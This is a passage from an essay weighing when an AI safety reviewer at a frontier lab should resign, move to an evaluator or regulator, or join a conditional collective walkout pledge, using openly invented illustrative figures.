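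When he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith said he would count it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do roughly the public writing he wanted to do. If he came to think that joining had been a mistake, he wrote, "I aspire to simply admit that I messed up, and to leave." He thought he was more likely to leave because he could do better work elsewhere. He also wrote that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race on its own. A reader, Michael Dickens, asked what would make that a good idea, a fair question for anyone whose reasons for staying depend on it.

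The loss of writing time is easy to recognise, but a person whose judgement had drifted might never recognise "a mistake". A more useful condition would name an event and a date. The reviewer might decide to leave if the lab releases a model that failed one of the lab's own required tests, or if by June the reviewer no longer attends launch meetings. Telling a trusted friend outside the company makes the decision harder to forget. Telling a manager makes it an exit threat, which may prevent the event but may also lead the manager to plan for the reviewer's departure.

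Losing a say over releases is a sensible condition for leaving, as the invented figures show. Suppose that after one year the lab takes the reviewer off launch decisions, and the yearly chance of stopping a grave failure falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Staying for the remaining two years would then protect people by only 0.2 points more than a replacement in the same reduced job would. A warning would add 0.5 points of protection, and probably more, because the reviewer could now report a specific change that outsiders could ask the lab about. Leaving would therefore be the better choice, though it was not at the start.

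Staying also keeps the choice open, since a reviewer can resign next year but may not get the job back after leaving. The option to resign has value only if the reviewer would use it. Someone who has stayed after two of their own conditions for resigning were met should probably stop counting the option as a benefit. Such conditions can also be too rigid, since a lab might skip a required test because it has replaced it with a better one. It therefore makes sense to treat a met condition as a strong presumption in favour of leaving, and to ask someone outside the company to judge any excuse for staying.

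### Moving to an evaluator or a regulator

Many safety researchers who leave the labs move to organisations that test or regulate them, yet much of the argument for staying assumes that someone who leaves stops protecting people. Suppose an evaluator offers the reviewer a job with a 0.8 per cent yearly chance of stopping a grave failure at one lab, and the evaluator's next choice would be half as effective. Hiring the reviewer then adds 0.4 points a year, or 1.2 over three years. With the warning, the reviewer's total rises from −2.5 to −1.3, so staying is still better. The same move raises the researcher's total from +0.2 to +1.4, most of it from the new job.

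If the evaluator works with three labs and the reviewer would be equally useful at each, the job adds 3.6 points and the reviewer should take it. An evaluator can also take a good test from one lab to another, which a lab employee usually can't. But the reviewer may have to choose between the warning and the job, because an organisation that needs a lab's permission to enter may not want to hire someone who has just denounced that lab.

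A regulator doesn't need a lab's permission, and can compel it to do things that an evaluator can only recommend. But it also pays much less, moves more slowly and may see a model only after the important decisions have been made. A former reviewer could be especially valuable there, because few officials know which questions a lab would find hard to answer. The reviewer might still achieve little under a government that doesn't want to regulate AI, so the value of joining a regulator can change with an election.

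### A conditional walkout

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* proposes a way for staff to stop work without resigning or being the first to stop. Each signer would promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for an agreed number of months if enough people at every leading lab promised the same. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would publish the number of signers at each lab without naming the labs, and keep the signers' names secret unless the pledge took effect.

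Like a condition for resigning, the pledge commits people in advance, but it depends on their colleagues' actions rather than their employer's. It also addresses the usual reason for staying, that a rival will carry on regardless, because nobody has to stop until people at rival labs have agreed to stop too. Even if the pledge were never fulfilled, the public would learn how many researchers were willing to give something up, which is more than they learn from an open letter.

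The requirement that protects signers also makes the pledge unlikely to take effect. The proposal suggests seven labs, including two in China. If each had a 60 per cent chance of reaching the required number (an invented figure) and the chances were independent, the chance of all seven reaching it would be less than 3 per cent. The true figure would be higher because the chances would rise and fall together, since a frightening incident would alarm people everywhere. Dropping the Chinese labs would also raise the chance, but signers would again fear that a rival will carry on.

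Signers could also lose their jobs. Many researchers at American labs are foreign citizens, and those on the common H-1B work visa have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their position. Chinese researchers might face worse. The proposal has no way to check that a signer works at a lab without some risk that the lab finds out. Staff who have just watched colleagues dismissed over outside contacts would have good reason to ask about that risk before signing.
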